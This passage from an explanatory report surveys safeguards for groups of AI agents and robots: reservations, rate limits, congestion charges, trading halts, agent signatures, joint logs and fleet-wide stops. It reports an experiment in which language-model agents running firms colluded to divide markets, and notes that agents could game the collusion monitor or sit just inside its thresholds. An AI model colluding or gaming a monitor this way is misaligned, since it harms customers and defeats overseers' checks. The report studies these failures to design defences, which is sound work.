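If all three robots arrive at once, the first enters immediately, the second waits 6 minutes and the third waits 12. The rule therefore delays the robots by a total of 18 minutes and saves the workers a 6-minute blockage. If one worker would have been stuck, the rule is worthwhile only if a worker's minute is worth at least three robot minutes. If three workers would have been stuck, the rule saves as much time as it uses, before counting the risk of a fire.

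In the earlier test, the robots met in one shift out of four, so the average cost is 4.5 robot minutes a shift. The cost rises steeply in a busier warehouse. If trips begin at random, queueing theory gives:

| Trips through the corridor per hour | Share of time in use | Average wait per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 1.3 minutes |
| 6 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes |

A reservation prevents the blockage but doesn't create any capacity. At nine trips an hour, the owner would do better to widen the corridor.

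Railways have used this safeguard on single-track lines since the nineteenth century. A driver may enter a section only while carrying its token, and the equipment releases one token at a time. The safeguard failed at Abermule in Wales in 1921, when station staff handed a driver back the token for the section he had just left. He didn't check it, and 17 people died in a head-on collision.

Software would catch that mistake but could fail in other ways. If a robot breaks down while holding the reservation, the other robots wait indefinitely. If the reservation expires after 10 minutes, the next robot may enter while the broken one is still inside. A sensor that confirms the corridor is empty solves this, as long as the sensor works.

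### Rate limits and congestion charges

A rate limit caps how often each agent can make a request. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, has long allowed a program to make 60 requests an hour to its main interface without signing in, and 5,000 if it does. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue each made 30 requests a second. Limiting each to one request a minute would have cut the load by a factor of 1,800. But an operator can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the system can tell operators apart.

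A congestion charge instead makes each user pay for the delay it causes others. At the help desk described earlier, which can handle 60 requests an hour, that delay depends heavily on how busy the desk already is:

| Requests already arriving per hour | Delay to others from one more |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15 seconds |
| 50 | 33 minutes |
| 58 | 29 hours |

A fee that rises and falls with the delay gives an agent with no urgent task a reason to call later. A flat fee would be far too high at quiet times or far too low at busy ones.

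Stockholm tested a charge on cars entering and leaving the inner city from January to July 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth and rose again when the trial ended. The fall and rise together are much better evidence that the charge reduced traffic than the fall alone would be. The city made the charge permanent in 2007.

A charge affects an agent only if money is part of its goal, and a rich operator may simply pay. Charges can also reduce how much work gets done, as the queue-jumping fee did in Huang and colleagues' simulation.

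### Trading halts and rights of way

A five-second halt helped to end the Flash Crash. American exchanges have since introduced a similar rule for individual shares, called limit up–limit down. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. This breaks the feedback loop, because the programs can't respond to one another's trades, and it gives people time to check whether anything has happened to explain the price change.

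Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, American markets had nearly 1,300 of these pauses, many of them in funds that hold a collection of shares. Traders who couldn't see current prices for those shares had trouble working out what the funds were worth, and some investors sold at very low prices. China introduced a halt for its whole stock market on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes, which can help trigger it. Chinese shares were already falling, though, so it's unclear how much the rule contributed.

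A flying drone can't just stop, so it needs a rule for who gives way. American regulations require small drones to yield to all other aircraft, but this doesn't settle which of two drones should yield. Since 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration has allowed competing delivery companies, including Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas by exchanging their planned routes. Each company can then plan around flights that others have already filed. This works between competitors because they have to reveal only when and where they will fly, not what they are carrying or how their software makes decisions. It doesn't protect against a drone whose owner hasn't filed a route.

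### Identifying agents

Rate limits, charges and rights of way work better when others can tell whose agent they are dealing with. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan (2025) argues that agents need shared external systems, much as the web needs HTTPS for secure connections. These systems would link actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harmful actions.

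The first of these functions already exists in part. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to each request it sends to a website. The website can check the signature against a published key to confirm that the request came from the agent. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, runs a similar check. More elaborate credentials also include who an agent is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do.

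A signature shows where a request came from but not whether the agent will behave well. A website can use signatures to apply one limit to all of an operator's agents, and they could help a platform disclose that five agreeing messages have a common source. Identification is least useful when agents exist for only a few minutes, because an investigator can learn little from the name of an agent that has disappeared unless a lasting record links it to an operator.

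Attaching a user's name to every request reduces privacy, because websites can then track what people read through their agents. A less intrusive scheme would show the website only that a known operator vouches for the agent, and the operator would identify the user if a court or regulator demanded it. The operator would still see everything people do through their agents.

### Joint logs

To study a combined effect, investigators have to put the records of several agents in chronological order. An operator can make its own log hard to falsify by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which reveals later changes. This doesn't help investigators order the records if the operators use different clocks or refuse to share their logs.

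Financial markets provide an example of a joint log. When regulators investigated the Flash Crash, no single record covered all the trading, and they took nearly five months to publish their full report. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, to build one. The resulting system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, took years to build. Brokers must report data to it, and it tracks each order from start to finish. Critics objected to storing so much information about investors in one place, and in 2025 the commission stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

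A log that shows every competitor's plans could also help sellers' pricing agents collude, which is why the RealPage settlement restricts the use of competitors' confidential data. A neutral body can hold the log and give investigators access after an incident without letting the agents read it.

### Someone who can stop every agent

A group of agents may keep working after one of them halts, so an emergency stop has to reach all of them. California now has a similar requirement for driverless cars. The state law that lets first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds also lets emergency officials declare an area off limits. Each company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

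The order tells cars to move away, which would have been much more useful in San Francisco than telling them to stop. It applies to every company, so officials don't have to work out whose cars are in the way. The order would be hard to follow in another large blackout, because cars would have to pass traffic lights that were out while their remote operators were busy.

On the open internet, nobody can halt all the agents involved in an incident. An operator can shut down only its own agents, and a service can block only those that use it. A person with the power to halt them all could also do great damage by mistake, for example by stopping agents halfway through hospital orders. It would be safer to limit that power to one place or service, and to decide in advance what each agent must finish or hand over before it stops.

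### Markets and institutions for agents

Some researchers want to combine these safeguards into whole markets for agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that general AI will first appear as a group of specialised agents working together rather than as one system. They propose "sandbox economies", in which agents trade with one another under market rules, with audits, reputations and oversight.

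*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies economies of AI agents by whether somebody designed them and how easily their effects pass into the ordinary economy. If nobody intervenes, these economies will develop unplanned. A closed, designed economy would suit testing agents before they enter a high-risk sector. Closed economies protect outsiders best, but their agents can't do tasks that affect anything outside, such as delivering a parcel.

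These are designs rather than tests. The best experimental evidence comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two language-model agents each ran a firm and chose how much of two products to make, and the price of a product fell as its total output rose. Such firms can collude by dividing the market so that each takes over one product.

The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rules about collusion, and in the second, their prompts contained a ban on it. In the third, a program checked public figures after each round for signs of market division. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that changed their behaviour could earn credits to reduce their fines. The agents could see how they stood under the rules, and a log recorded every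 decision. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and instructions alone also had little effect in other experiments. Enforcement lowered the average grade in all six combinations of models, including pairs from different companies. If enforcement had no effect, all six averages would move in the same direction only one time in 32.

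The reasoning behind the rules is that collusion stops paying when:

chance of detection × loss from the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If colluding earns an extra $300 and the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty must be at least $1,200. If the program needs four rounds of evidence before it acts, the penalty must also outweigh the extra profit from those rounds. A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), bases a general theory on this idea. It argues that training can't guarantee how agents will behave once they interact, so the surrounding rules should make good conduct the most profitable choice.

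The experiment suggests that enforcement works better than instructions, but it is uncertain how much customers benefit. The program checked for concentrated markets and specialised firms, and the researchers used the same two features to grade collusion. An agent could therefore improve its grade by changing its mix of products while keeping total output low and prices high. The firms' profits fell by 16%, which suggests a real effect, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that fines caused part of the fall. The average price customers paid would have been a better test.

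The rules also needed constant enforcement. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so the threat of penalties alone rarely made the agents comply. It also suspended a firm 12 times, which left the other as a monopolist because the market had only two firms. The researchers knew what competitive behaviour would look like because they had designed the market, whereas a real regulator would have to estimate it. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds, and they have not yet tested larger markets or firms that can communicate with each other.

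### What the 2026 recommendations cover

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities for AI safety and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. For groups of agents, it calls for research into agent identification, reputation systems and where best to intervene. It finds that identification has advanced furthest, although some popular agents still ignore the website files that list what crawlers should leave alone. Tools for detecting and remedying harm are less mature and mostly work within individual systems.

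A companion report on managing the risks of agents advises developers to set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and to work out how errors could spread. It advises companies that deploy agents to test them together, even if each has passed its own tests. Safeguards include limits on how many agents can run at once and how far they can pass a task along, and separate operating systems to stop one agent's failure from spreading. The report considers stability among several agents one of the newest principles in the field, and says that no single party can ensure it.

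The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues concentrates on who can act. It sorts deployments by how much governance the agents have in common:

| Governance | How it would look for the robots | Who could require reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One company runs all three | That company |
| Federated | Three companies share a warehouse under agreed rules | The companies and the warehouse owner together |
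| Open | Robots from unknown companies meet on a public pavement | No single body, so governments, standards bodies and companies would have to act together |

Under the framework, an organisation should work out where its system fits in the framework before choosing safeguards, and recognise where its control ends. This is more useful than a general checklist, because an emergency stop that works inside one company may not stop a supplier's agent. The framework identifies gaps for policymakers but includes no policy recommendations.

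Few of these safeguards are binding on language-model agents. Singapore's framework for such agents is guidance, and so is the Chinese industry ministry's advice to give agents only the permissions they need. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but most duties for those systems don't apply yet, and the logging requirement covers each system separately, not jointly. The binding rules are mostly in older fields, such as trading and aviation, where a regulator already controlled access.

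### When the monitor fails or an operator stays out

Many of these safeguards depend on a central monitor, which can break down. Suppose the warehouse's reservation server fails in 1% of shifts, and the robots then enter freely. The average blockage is still only 1% of the earlier 1.5 minutes a shift, or about one second. But this assumes that failures don't tend to coincide with emergencies, and a power cut could both disable the server and start an evacuation. The robots should therefore wait outside when they lose contact with the server, since that delays only deliveries.

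A monitor also gives power to whoever runs it. A warehouse owner with a robot of its own could let that robot go first. Published rules and a log that others can check, as in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, would make such favouritism easier to spot. They wouldn't help if the rules themselves were unfair, so operators also need someone independent to complain to.

Rules that operators can choose to ignore may achieve much less than the number who join would suggest. A reservation prevents two robots from meeting only if both use it. If m out of n operators join and any two robots are equally likely to meet, the share of meetings it prevents is:

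m × (m − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

If two of the three warehouse operators take part, both operators are participants in one third of the possible pairs. That share is 22% when five out of ten take part and 62% when eight out of ten do. Operators that stay out also never have to wait, which rewards them for staying out.

A gate that opens only for a robot with a reservation solves this problem in the warehouse, because every robot has to use the gate. But a website that refused all unsigned requests would also shut out many of the readers it was trying to protect, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either.
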